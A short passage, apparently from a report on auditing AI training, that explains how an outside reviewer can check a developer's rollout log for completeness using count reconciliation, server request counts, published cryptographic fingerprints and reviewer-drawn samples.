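- **With open weights, data and training code,** an independent group can run the matched experiments itself, although the results may not apply to a company's larger private model.

A reviewer who relies on the developer's log also needs some assurance that it is complete. The number of rollouts started should equal the total used, excluded and still running, and the generation servers' request counts provide a separate check. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log at regular intervals, which would reveal later changes to old entries. The reviewer, not the developer, should then draw the random sample.
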